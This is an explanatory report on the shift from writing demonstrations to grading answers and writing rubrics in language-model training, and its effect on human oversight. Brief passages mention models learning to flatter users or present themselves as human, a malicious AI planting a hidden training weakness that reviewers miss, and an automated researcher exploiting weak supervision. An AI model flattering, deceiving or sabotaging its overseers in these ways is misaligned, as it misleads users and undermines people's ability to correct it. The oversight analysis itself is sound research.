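# Writing answers versus grading them: effects on human oversight of language models

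## How human work in model training moved from writing to grading

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of existing text, after which it can continue a document but does not reliably do what a user asks. To turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT, developers pay people to write examples of good answers or to judge answers the model has produced. Both jobs mattered in the early 2020s. Since then the work has shifted towards judging, and more recently towards writing criteria that a machine uses to judge answers.

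The change from writing to grading may affect oversight, meaning people's ability to steer what a model learns and to catch its mistakes. A grader starts from the model's text instead of a blank page. Whether people supervise as well this way depends on human attention and judgment as much as on machine learning.

### One prompt, two jobs

Suppose a user types, "My neighbour is lying on the floor and won't respond. What should I do?" A request like this is called a prompt. In the writing job, a worker sees only the prompt. She works out what a frightened person needs to know and writes instructions to call an ambulance, check for breathing and a pulse, start chest compressions if there is neither, and send someone to find a defibrillator. The developer receives the prompt and her full answer. An answer that a person writes for a model to imitate is called a demonstration.

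Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations. The training software feeds the model the prompt and then the worker's answer, one fragment at a time, and at each step adjusts the model to make the worker's next fragment slightly more probable. After thousands of demonstrations, the model answers new prompts in much the same way. It also learns choices the worker made without thinking, such as the answer's length and what comes first.

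In the grading job, a rater (a person who grades model output, whether a crowdworker or an expert) sees the same prompt with two answers the model has produced. Answer A starts with calling an ambulance and then explains chest compressions. Answer B is longer and kinder and mentions the defibrillator, but it doesn't mention the ambulance until the fourth paragraph. The rater picks A. The developer receives the prompt, both answers and a single mark showing that the rater preferred A to B. This kind of grade is a comparison. The mark doesn't show why the rater chose A, whether she thought both answers were poor, or what she would have written herself.

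A model cannot imitate a grade the way it imitates a written answer, so developers gather many comparisons from raters and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes in a prompt and one answer and returns a number, and its training pushes the number for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one. The main model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater has to read the answers in this last stage, because the reward model predicts which ones raters would have preferred. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

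### InstructGPT and Llama 2

OpenAI used both writing and grading to train InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that a team of about 40 contractors did both. The contractors wrote example answers, called demonstrations, for roughly 13,000 training prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine model answers at a time. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 more prompts with no human labels.

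The contractors also had to write prompts, because few users of the original GPT-3 typed instructions to it. They wrote about nine in ten of the prompts used for demonstrations, compared with one in five of those used for ranking.

Raters liked the model better after supervised fine-tuning on written answers, and better still after RLHF, which used grades. In direct comparisons they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. These evaluations were also grades, mostly from the team that had supplied the training data, but a separate group of contractors who had supplied none had similar preferences. The training raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high for such a complex task, though two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

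A year later, Meta shifted more of the human work from writing to grading with Llama 2, a family of models it released for others to use. For the supervised stage, workers wrote both the prompt and the answer. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *LLAMA 2* that they set aside millions of ready-made examples from outside datasets because a much smaller set of careful demonstrations gave better results. They stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. To check quality, they manually compared the human answers in 180 examples with answers from the model they had just fine-tuned. To their surprise, the model's answers were "often competitive" with the human ones, and they concluded that they could move effort from writing answers to comparing them.

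The check covered only 180 examples, and "often competitive" is an impression, not a win rate. The finding is that a model trained on these workers' answers already wrote about as well as the workers did, so paying for more answers of the same standard looked like poor value. It does not show that the model wrote better than people can. Answers from better writers might still have been worth buying, since Touvron and colleagues noticed that demonstrations from different vendors could lead to markedly different models. They also argued for grading because people can judge answers they could not have written, an argument that does not depend on the 180 examples.

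Meta went on to collect 1,418,091 comparisons, about fifty for every demonstration. Raters still wrote the prompts. For each prompt, they chose between answers from two variants of the model and marked how much better their choice was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure.

Meta needed so many comparisons partly because old ones became less useful as Llama 2 improved. The model's answers drifted away from the ones the reward model had learned from, and a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar text. So Meta gathered comparisons in weekly batches and collected new ones on the latest model's answers before each round of tuning.

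Model-written answers also began to serve as demonstrations. In a step that Touvron and colleagues call rejection sampling, the model produced several answers to a prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned on that answer much as it had earlier fine-tuned on a worker's answer. People wrote none of this text, though their comparisons had shaped the reward model's choice.

### What the workers do now

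Plain grading still employs many people. Hundreds of contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT and rate and critique its replies, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked internal documents. Among other things, they are training the chatbot to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told Cox that it also uses human review. According to a document cited in Cox's follow-up, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some of them review the others' work.

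Many raters are now professionals. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) describes firms that contract with lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade model answers. Nieman Lab found data companies recruiting journalists for work that includes drafting test prompts and grading answers for factual accuracy and grammar. Other workers correct bad answers instead of scoring them.

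Writing rubrics is the job that has grown most visibly. A rubric is a list of criteria that an answer to a particular prompt should meet, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens the work to designing a bar exam for lawyers. *Feeding the machine*, a feature that The Verge published in December 2025, gives an example from a medical benchmark that OpenAI released. A model answering a question about an unresponsive neighbour earns credit for advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and there are 16 further criteria. Workers told The Verge that refining a single rubric can easily take ten hours or more. People in the data industry said that AI companies order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run, though the people giving this estimate sell rubrics.

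Developers want rubrics because a preference alone is a crude training signal. A model trained on preferences may learn that praising users earns as much reward as checking the facts. Shan and Shao (2026) likewise argue in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a single number is hard to interpret and obscures the many ways an answer can be good or bad. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) provides some experimental support for using rubrics. In that paper, models trained on checklist scores did significantly better than those trained on one overall rating per answer.

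Once a rubric exists, a model can do the grading, and *Autorubric* (2026) shows how little human time this requires. Its training experiment used 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria that experts had curated. A Google model checked every answer against the criteria, and the resulting score served as the reward. The set-up implies that the model graded about 12,800 answers for about $12, or a tenth of a cent each, which is less than any human rater would cost. The average training score rose modestly, from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the prompts, and then slipped.

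The rubrics themselves are now partly machine-made. The experts in *APTER* (2026) write and review a general framework of criteria for their field. The system turns the framework into a rubric for each query, and expert feedback calibrates the result. *Rubricon* (2026) automates more of the job. A small model was trained on 1,204 medical prompts, with machine-made rubrics supplying the reward, and then tested on 500 prompts it had not seen. It scored higher than the same model did after training on rubrics from a rival automatic method. Human experts wrote the criteria for the final scoring, so their role had shifted from supplying the training signal to setting the standard for evaluation. The test did not compare either automatic method with expert rubrics as a training reward.

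Rubric writing differs from both writing demonstrations and rating answers. Rubric writers must work out what a good answer needs, as demonstration writers do, while raters can skip that step. But rubric writers do not write the answer themselves and may never grade one. Some projects first ask them to find a prompt that the model answers badly, so they have read the model's attempt before they list any criteria.

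People also still write prompts and "golden outputs", the industry's term for ideal answers that accompany rubrics. Some also write out the reasoning that leads to the answer. Demand for this work is strongest where models are weak, so data companies advertise for specialists rather than fluent writers in general. Edwin Chen, who runs the data company Surge AI, told The Verge that the new forms of training data are "almost complementary" to the old ones, and AI companies were still buying both.

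It seems clear that human work has shifted from writing toward grading since Llama 2, but it is hard to say how far. The InstructGPT and Llama 2 papers are first-hand accounts of how major models were trained, and they include counts. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes from journalists' interviews, leaked documents and academic experiments on small models. AI companies guard the details of their training, and none of these sources shows how workers divide their hours between writing and grading.

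### Four parts of oversight quality

Whether the move to grading has made human supervision worse depends on what counts as good supervision. Oversight quality means how accurate, complete, independent of the model, and consistent over time human supervision is. Supervision can have some of these qualities without the others, as when a rater is fully independent of the model but wrong.

Accuracy is whether the judgment is right. One contractor, who has worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose between outputs at random or deliberately picked the worst. Those grades look the same in the data as anyone else's. Most inaccurate grades are honest mistakes, as when a rater without medical training prefers the answer with the wrong compression rate because it sounds more confident.

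A judgment is complete if it covers everything that matters. A text can state something false, or it can leave out something the reader needs. For example, an answer about the neighbour might describe CPR correctly but never mention a defibrillator. A rater who checks it line by line will find nothing wrong and will pass it, even though it meets only some of the 19 criteria.

A judgment is independent if it comes from the person and not from a model. The contractors in Cox's follow-up are not allowed to use AI in their work, and reviewers can't even use Grammarly, a writing aid. Some contractors use AI anyway, and employers have fired people for it. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better submits the chatbot's preference as a human judgment. Raters can also lose independence without breaking any rule, if they read a fluent answer and adopt its view of the question without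 noticing.

Steadiness is whether a rater applies the same standard over time. If a rater marks down an answer in the morning for not mentioning the ambulance until the fourth paragraph, then accepts the same fault in the afternoon, the two judgments give the reward model contradictory training data.

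## What a written answer and a grade each tell the training process

Training software uses one formula for demonstrations and another for comparisons. These formulas explain much about which faults people can correct by writing or by grading, and how people's own mistakes get into the model.

### Imitating a written answer

Software trains a model by adjusting it again and again to lower a number called the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, as Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) write it in *Balancing the Budget*, the loss is the average over all demonstrations of

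−log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer a person wrote, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model, given x, would produce exactly y. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1 and large when it is tiny.

The fragments that a model predicts one by one are called tokens. The probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

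−log π(y | x) = −log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁) − log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

Each term in the loss covers one token, given the prompt and what the person wrote before it. Suppose the worker answering the question about the unresponsive neighbour starts with "Call", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.2. The word then adds 1.6 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the word adds only 0.2.

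Every word of the demonstration has its own term in the formula, so every word affects the model, including the wrong ones. If the worker misremembers the rate for chest compressions, training makes the wrong rate more probable. The formula also gives the rate no more weight than a comma. Because it includes no bad answers, it raises the probability of the written answer at the expense of all others, without distinguishing those that are nearly as good from those that would kill someone.

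When many people write answers to similar prompts, the training loss is lowest if the model gives each answer as often as they do. If one writer in ten gives a particular wrong answer, a model that imitates them perfectly gives it a tenth of the time.

### Fitting a comparison

For comparisons, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

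P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(x, A) − R(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

R(x, A) is the reward, the reward model's score for answer A to prompt x. The function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, an advantage of 1 gives 73%, and an advantage of 3 gives 95%. To train the reward model, developers lower

−log σ(R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected))

which is the form that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) use in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Only the difference between the rewards appears, so adding ten to both changes nothing. The numbers have no fixed meaning as a result. On one benchmark, the best reward model that Wang and colleagues trained gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and they warn that a score makes sense only next to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

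A label with two possible values carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Real labels carry less. If every pair had a right answer and raters erred independently, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters would mean each rater was right about 84% of the time, and each label would carry roughly a third of a bit. A ranking of nine answers covers 36 pairs but carries at most about 18.5 bits, because nine answers can be ordered in only 362,880 ways.

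By the same measure, a 40-token demonstration carries 80 bits if the model gave each token a probability of one in four. That figure overstates the advantage of writing, because many of those bits reflect choices of phrasing that no one cares about. A comparison's one bit can reflect a quality that matters, if the two answers differ in that quality and the rater notices.

### Answers the model rarely produces

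Raters normally see only answers sampled from the model. If the best kind of answer to a prompt has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it would appear in about 0.2% of pairs. With one pair for each of 33,000 such prompts, raters would see it about 66 times. Ranking nine answers instead of two raises the chance of seeing it to 0.9% per prompt. A person writing a demonstration can supply that kind of answer on the first try.

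The reward model might still learn something from 66 examples, and reinforcement learning can make a rare answer common once the model has produced it and received a high score. Grading is most limited when the model almost never produces the wanted behaviour.

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) compared demonstrations with labelled pairs of answers in *Show, Don't Tell*. Their method, DITTO, fine-tunes a model on a handful of demonstrations, has it write its own answers, and then trains it to prefer the demonstrations to those answers, repeating the cycle as the model improves. For an email task, one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and also labelled 500 pairs of answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model. Training on pairs from the original Mistral never matched the style of the demonstrations, even with all 500 labels. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral on the demonstrations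 first, to bring its samples closer to the target, but matching DITTO still took more than 500 comparisons.

This test was small, with one person's labels and a score based on 20 pairs of outputs, and Shaikh and colleagues call it preliminary. Imitating a personal email style also favours demonstrations, since a general-purpose model is unlikely to sound like one particular person. In a larger study with 16 participants, people preferred DITTO's emails in 72% of comparisons. Plain supervised fine-tuning won 60%, and GPT-4 with the participants' own prompts won 44%. Participants could start from GPT-4 drafts and often changed nearly half the text, so some of the demonstrations were heavily edited machine writing.

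Raghavendra and colleagues found a related problem with school mathematics. They trained models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Before this training, the models often answered a problem with a single word or phrase. Even 10,000 comparisons did not teach them to reason step by step in the required format, but using a tenth of the budget for demonstrations first largely fixed this. DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, and these models started far from the wanted style. Sampling was not the obstacle here, since the comparison pairs contained worked reasoning.

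A mathematical result seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons narrow down the true reward more than demonstrations do for an agent that follows trajectories (sequences of states and actions). A demonstration implies only that one trajectory is at least as good as every other from the same starting point, while comparisons can also rank the other trajectories against each other.

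In the proof, people can compare any two possible trajectories, but raters of language models compare two answers that the model happened to write to one prompt. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) similarly distinguishes demonstrations, which do not depend on anything the agent did, from corrections, which start from the agent's own attempt. The sampling limit therefore comes from which answers are available, not from comparison itself. A developer can loosen it by including human-written answers in the pairs, which is roughly what DITTO does.

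### Faults that both answers share

Suppose both answers about the neighbour give the wrong compression rate, and that this fault lowers the true value of each by the same amount, c. Write the rest of their value as a and b. The difference is then

(a − c) − (b − c) = a − b

When two answers contain the same fault, the rater's choice between them depends on tone, order, length and whatever else differs, however dangerous the fault is. The label therefore carries no information about the fault.

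A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), illustrates the formula with a real pair of replies from a public dataset. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second reply. If both replies had named Zuma, the person would still have picked one, and training would have pushed the model towards it.

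Comparisons are weakest on the model's most regular mistakes, because the reward model learns about a fault from pairs in which only one answer has it. If a fault appears in a share q of the model's answers, such pairs make up 2q(1 − q) of the total. That is half the pairs for a fault in half of all answers, 9.5% for a fault in 95% of answers, and 0.2% for an omission in 999 answers out of 1,000. The last case is the sampling limit again, because the model rarely produces an answer that avoids the omission.

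Some projects let raters mark that neither answer is valid. Wang and colleagues did this but left those judgments out of the training data. The guidelines for the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), keep the option only for "egregious issues". If both answers do what the prompt asks without a critical error, raters must pick one, even if both could be much better.

Rating each answer separately records how good or bad it is, whereas a comparison records only how it differs from another answer. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 736 clinicians made 26,804 blind comparisons of model answers to medical questions. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness and accuracy, with negative scores for clinically meaningful failures. The model that clinicians preferred most received failing harmlessness scores 18.0% of the time, compared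 with 6.8% for the model ranked second from the bottom by preference. The models were not all tested on the same cases, so these figures do not rank them by safety, but they do show that a model can rank high in preference and still fail often.

Elhassan and colleagues also compared the answers within each pair and found that a substantial fraction of votes went to an answer rated no safer than the other. Because this count includes pairs in which both answers were perfectly safe and the clinician properly chose on other grounds, it measures how often a comparison is uninformative about safety rather than how often clinicians chose badly. The study is close to the grading this report covers because experts judged real model answers, though they did so to evaluate models rather than to train them.

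### How much better?

A comparison also leaves out how much better the preferred answer is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) illustrate this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* with an example of three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B polishes the answers to the other two, for 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method given only win-or-lose labels can always find the model its developer would most prefer, because different values can produce identical labels.

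The Bradley–Terry model is supposed to recover strength of preference from how often people choose each answer. But nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. Both rates are near 100%, so the formula treats both improvements as equally large. Most datasets also have only one comparison per pair, so they don't show how often people would choose each answer.

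To measure how much better one answer was than another, Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would hypothetically pay to swap the worse answer for the better one. They gathered more than 25,000 such judgments, and raters reported that the question added roughly 6–10% to the time per item. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons. This is partly because the test used the same kind of judgment as the training, but the amounts also improved results on separate benchmarks. The extra time is short enough that collecting only plain comparisons seems wasteful. Meta's four-step scale for Llama 2 recorded some of the same information with less effort.

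### Errors that average out and errors that do not

So far the raters have chosen correctly between answers. When they choose wrongly, the effect on the reward model depends on whether their mistakes consistently favor the same kind of answer.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give a formal version of this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They let the reward depend on the rater's state s, which covers things like mood and attention:

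P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(R(x, A | s) − R(x, B | s))

The reward model never receives s. It fits the average of these probabilities over all the states in which raters worked.

If A is truly better by 0.5, unbiased raters prefer it σ(0.5), or 62%, of the time. If instead half the raters have a personal bias of 1.0 towards A and the other half have the same bias towards B, the first half prefer A 82% of the time and the second half 38%, for an average of 60%. The reward model fitted to this average still ranks A higher, but puts its advantage at about 0.4 instead of 0.5.

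If every rater leans towards B by 1.0, A's apparent advantage is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and raters choose A σ(−0.5) = 38% of the time. The reward model therefore learns, wrongly, that B is better. Collecting more labels makes the developer more certain of this wrong answer, because the standard error falls from about 5 percentage points with a hundred labels to half a point with ten thousand, while the estimate stays near 38%.

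Often only some of the labels will have the bias. If f is the share of labels that raters gave in the shifted state, and δ is the change in probability that the state causes, the average preference becomes

p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the unbiased probability. In the example δ is about −0.245, so A keeps its lead until half the labels come from biased raters, at which point the vote is even. On close calls a much smaller share is enough. Suppose 20% of labels come from a state that shifts choices by 15 points. An even 50% becomes 53%, and the reward difference moves by 0.12.

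Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the shift. In the idealised version that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, it multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by e^(Δ/λ), where Δ is the error in the reward difference and λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. With Δ = 0.12 and an illustrative λ of 0.1, the odds roughly triple.

Shared error also reduces how much extra raters are worth. Suppose n raters judge the same item and the correlation between their errors is r. The average of their judgments is then only as precise as the average of

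n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent raters. Five raters with r = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7. At that correlation, no number of raters can count for more than two. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the formula to a workforce of 1,000 in groups of 200. With r at only 0.1 within each group, the thousand count as about 48.

Correlated errors among raters make their average less precise. If each group of raters leans its own way, hiring more groups helps. But a bias shared by every group stays in the average no matter how the developer recruits, even if the raters' remaining errors are independent.

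Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that strained or distressed raters may come to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation, but they report no measurements of this. The values of f, δ and r are illustrative, no one has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, and most of the evidence about strain comes from content moderators. But the algebra holds for any shared cause of error, such as a vague guideline, a taste for long answers or a machine suggestion that every rater sees.

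Wang and colleagues found a possible example of a shared error in real grading data. Their raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The second answer may have made a stronger impression because it came last, which would be a shared error. Stronger models may also have written more of the second answers, in which case the raters were right. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

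Standard quality checks do little to catch errors that raters share. To clean their labels, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments for each task and dropped tasks on which even those three were far apart. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and reached 0.88 after they removed tasks with no clear winner. This is a sensible way to remove careless or eccentric labels, but it doesn't catch a mistake that all the raters make, because such a mistake looks like consensus.

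Grading has an advantage over writing when people's errors are independent. A model that imitates ten writers, one of whom is wrong, learns to be wrong a tenth of the time. If nine raters in ten reject the same mistake, the reward model scores it low, and reinforcement learning can make it rarer than it was among the writers. This only works when some answers contain the mistake and others don't, and when most raters recognise it.

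### What the labels cost and what they buy

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) timed three annotation tasks for *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. For each Reddit post, an experienced contractor chose between two machine summaries, wrote a criticism of a third, and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. A comparison took 61.5 seconds on average, a criticism 182.5 seconds and a summary 195.5 seconds. At those rates, 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours and 5,000 summaries take about 270 hours.

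The averages leave out anything shorter than 20 seconds or longer than seven minutes. The same worker also did all three jobs for a post, so the later ones needed less reading. The ratio could be quite different for answers longer than two sentences. Criticising took almost as long as writing, but it produced information that a comparison cannot. 77% of the criticisms were mainly about coverage, meaning how well the summary captured the important information in the post.

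Training on human-written summaries worked less well than the contractors' skill would suggest. GPT-3 trained on 5,000 human summaries produced summaries that evaluators preferred to human ones 28.9% of the time. The rate was 31.3% when GPT-3 was trained on machine summaries that another model had revised in line with the criticisms. It was 27.3% with the unrevised machine summaries, which is within the margin of error of the result for human summaries. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the revised text was easier for the model to imitate.

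Using a reward model trained on the comparisons to pick the best of 64 machine summaries worked better than any of these. Combining that reward model with the model trained on revised summaries raised the figure to 50.8%, level with people. But the test doesn't isolate the value of a comparison, because this method needs 64 drafts for every answer. In its basic form, it also drew those drafts from a model already trained to follow instructions, while the fine-tuning runs started from plain GPT-3.

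In more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues fixed the total number of examples, at up to 20,000, and varied the split between demonstrations and comparisons. Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. Above that, the best mix included a larger share of comparisons as the total grew. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

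Those runs used the same cost for a demonstration and a comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues cite roughly equal published prices for human work, at 50 cents to a dollar for a demonstration and 67 cents for a comparison, but Scheurer's timings suggest that a demonstration costs three times as much. The larger the gap, the stronger the case for comparisons. However, the models were all small, and the annotators for mathematics and instruction-following were language models.

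Training can use a person's edit as a demonstration to imitate, or as a comparison in which the edited text is preferred to the original draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares the two uses. If an editor fixes only some of the faults, imitation teaches the model the remaining ones, while the comparison still correctly ranks the edited text above the draft.

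In their experiments, a language model acted as the editor, and the score measured how much editing the trained model's text still needed, relative to its length. On summaries, imitating a thorough editor cut this score from 0.95 to 0.54, but imitating a partial editor cut it only to 0.93. Training on the same edits as comparisons worked better than imitation on emails with both editors, but on summaries with the thorough editor it made the model worse than no training. Combining the two methods lowered the summary scores to 0.21 and 0.36 for the two editors. Because the editors were simulated, these results are evidence about the training methods and not about people.

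*HelpSteer2-Preference* provides the best-matched test of two kinds of grade. For each prompt, human raters scored two answers on a five-point scale, then said which they preferred and by how much. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that check whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. Training on helpfulness scores gave 93.0% and training on comparisons gave 92.7%, but the comparison result was only 91.5% when the loss did not account for the strength of each preference. Training on scores first and comparisons afterwards gave 93.7%, and a further adjustment to the model raised this to 94.1%.

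These results don't establish that the format hardly matters. The raters scored both answers before comparing them, so the two sets of labels were not independent, and they correlate at 0.90. RewardBench also tests only which of two answers is better, so it can't show whether scores preserve information about faults that both answers share. The comparisons did add finer distinctions, since raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

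Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found a bigger difference in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* when they added distracting features to answers. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when judges compared two answers directly, and in 9% when they scored each answer separately. The judges were language models, so whether people are as easily distracted in a direct comparison remains to be tested.

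Written reasons did not improve on bare labels when Wang and colleagues used them to train reward models. Models trained to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1%, compared with 90.0% for the same kind of model trained on the choice alone. The researchers caution that the dataset was small and the reasons were free-form.

Reasons may be more useful when they are tied to a specific passage. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people mark the passages they liked and disliked and explain why. A model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers paired each version with the one before it. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary comparisons of two answers. Each label is still a single bit, but the two texts differ in one known place, so it is much clearer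 what the bit refers to.

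## The case for grading, and when checking is not easier than writing

Scheurer and colleagues' timings suggest that a comparison takes about a third as long as a demonstration. The time saved is useful only if people judge answers well. Supporters of grading also argue that people can judge work they could not have produced, which would make grading the better way to supervise a capable model even if both jobs took the same time.

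### The argument for grading

Jan Leike wrote *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* while he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. One of his reasons for optimism is that evaluating work is easier than producing it in a wide range of fields. If he is right, people can supervise a system that does a task better than they do. Researchers could then leave much of the work to AI and spend their time judging the results.

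Most of his examples come from ordinary life. Football fans who could never play professionally can tell who is winning. Shoppers compare smartphones without knowing how to build one. An employer can judge an employee's work with a small fraction of the effort the work took, and a company that couldn't do this would promote people more or less at random.

Leike's best numbers come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that once had separate committees review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Even so, the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of papers, so two committees that each accepted a random quarter would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. At 77% agreement, each committee would reject nearly half of the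 papers the other accepted. The reviewers did much better than chance, but luck played a part in decisions on borderline papers.

The Llama 2 team made a related argument about training data. Even skilled writers vary, so a model that learns from demonstrations picks up the worst writers' mistakes, and it can't do better than the best writers. Raters can mark down bad answers and recognise an answer better than any they could have written, much as people who can't paint can still judge a painting. The team applied this argument in its safety work, switching entirely to grading after a few thousand demonstrations of safe answers, when the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average worker's.

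Grading can remove the worst writers' mistakes if most raters recognise them. It can also lift a model above its best writers, but only if people can recognise quality that they cannot produce.

### Recognition, puzzles and taste

Researchers call the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it the generation-verification gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out that the term covers several different things, and they distinguish between facts, computational problems and matters of taste. Each offers an imperfect analogy for grading.

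For factual questions, writing an answer is like recalling a name, and grading one is like picking the name from a list, which is easier. A nurse who can't quite recall the rate for chest compressions may recognise it when she sees it, but only if she once learned it and the wrong rates look wrong to her. Davidson and colleagues note that it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than to reject "London". A fluent model's mistakes are usually plausible, as "London" is.

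The difference between writing and grading answers is analogous to P versus NP, an open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. A computer may need an impractical amount of time to fill in an enormous Sudoku grid, but it can check a completed grid for repeated numbers in one pass. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make their solutions harder to find than to check.

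Unlike every problem in NP, the question about the unconscious neighbour has no exact definition of a solution and no quick procedure for testing one. Even for puzzles, the quick procedure only tests whether a proposed solution works. Computer scientists know of no quick general way to check that a puzzle has no solution, or that a solution is the best one possible. Raters often face a task closer to these harder checks, such as deciding whether an answer has left out anything important.

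The Llama 2 team's argument for grading was about taste. People can see that Shakespeare wrote well without being able to write like him. But when two raters disagree about a poem, the developer cannot find out who is right, and if every rater is biased toward the same style, the developer cannot detect that bias from the data.

Leike himself lists cases where checking something is not easier than producing it. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is a signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test them without a laboratory, so many poor products are sold. The exceptions that matter most for oversight involve deliberate deception. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by manipulating only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would approve the code. If code is too dangerous to run, Leike thinks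 rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. According to Anthropic's summary, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets its errors through.

### Checks that need the skill to do the work

Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, offers a way to tell in advance when checking will be easy. The paper is about university mathematics, and it distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. A bounded check confirms an answer by a short procedure, without redoing the work. Suppose a model claims that the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) simply triples the vector (1, 1). A student with no idea how to find such a vector can still do the multiplication:

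(2×1 + 1×1, 1×1 + 2×1) = (3, 3)

The claim is right. The student has no such procedure for deciding whether a population is better described by a curve that keeps rising or by one that levels off, or whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible. Osano argues that these checks take about as much skill as doing the work, and often more, because a plausible mistake is easier to avoid than to spot. AI help is also most attractive for these tasks.

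A rater with a first-aid manual can check a compression rate in seconds, but she needs to know first aid to judge whether an answer gives a frightened person the right steps in the right order.

This is an argument, not an experiment, and it seems too strong when applied to comparisons. Certifying that a proof is correct takes a mathematician, but someone much less skilled may notice that one of two proofs contradicts itself. If many raters each have a little relevant knowledge and err independently, a reward model can combine what they know, but it still learns only about differences that such raters can see. Osano cites Selden and Selden (2003), who studied undergraduates judging whether purported proofs were valid. The students' accuracy could be poor, and they might go by the format and symbols instead of the logic.

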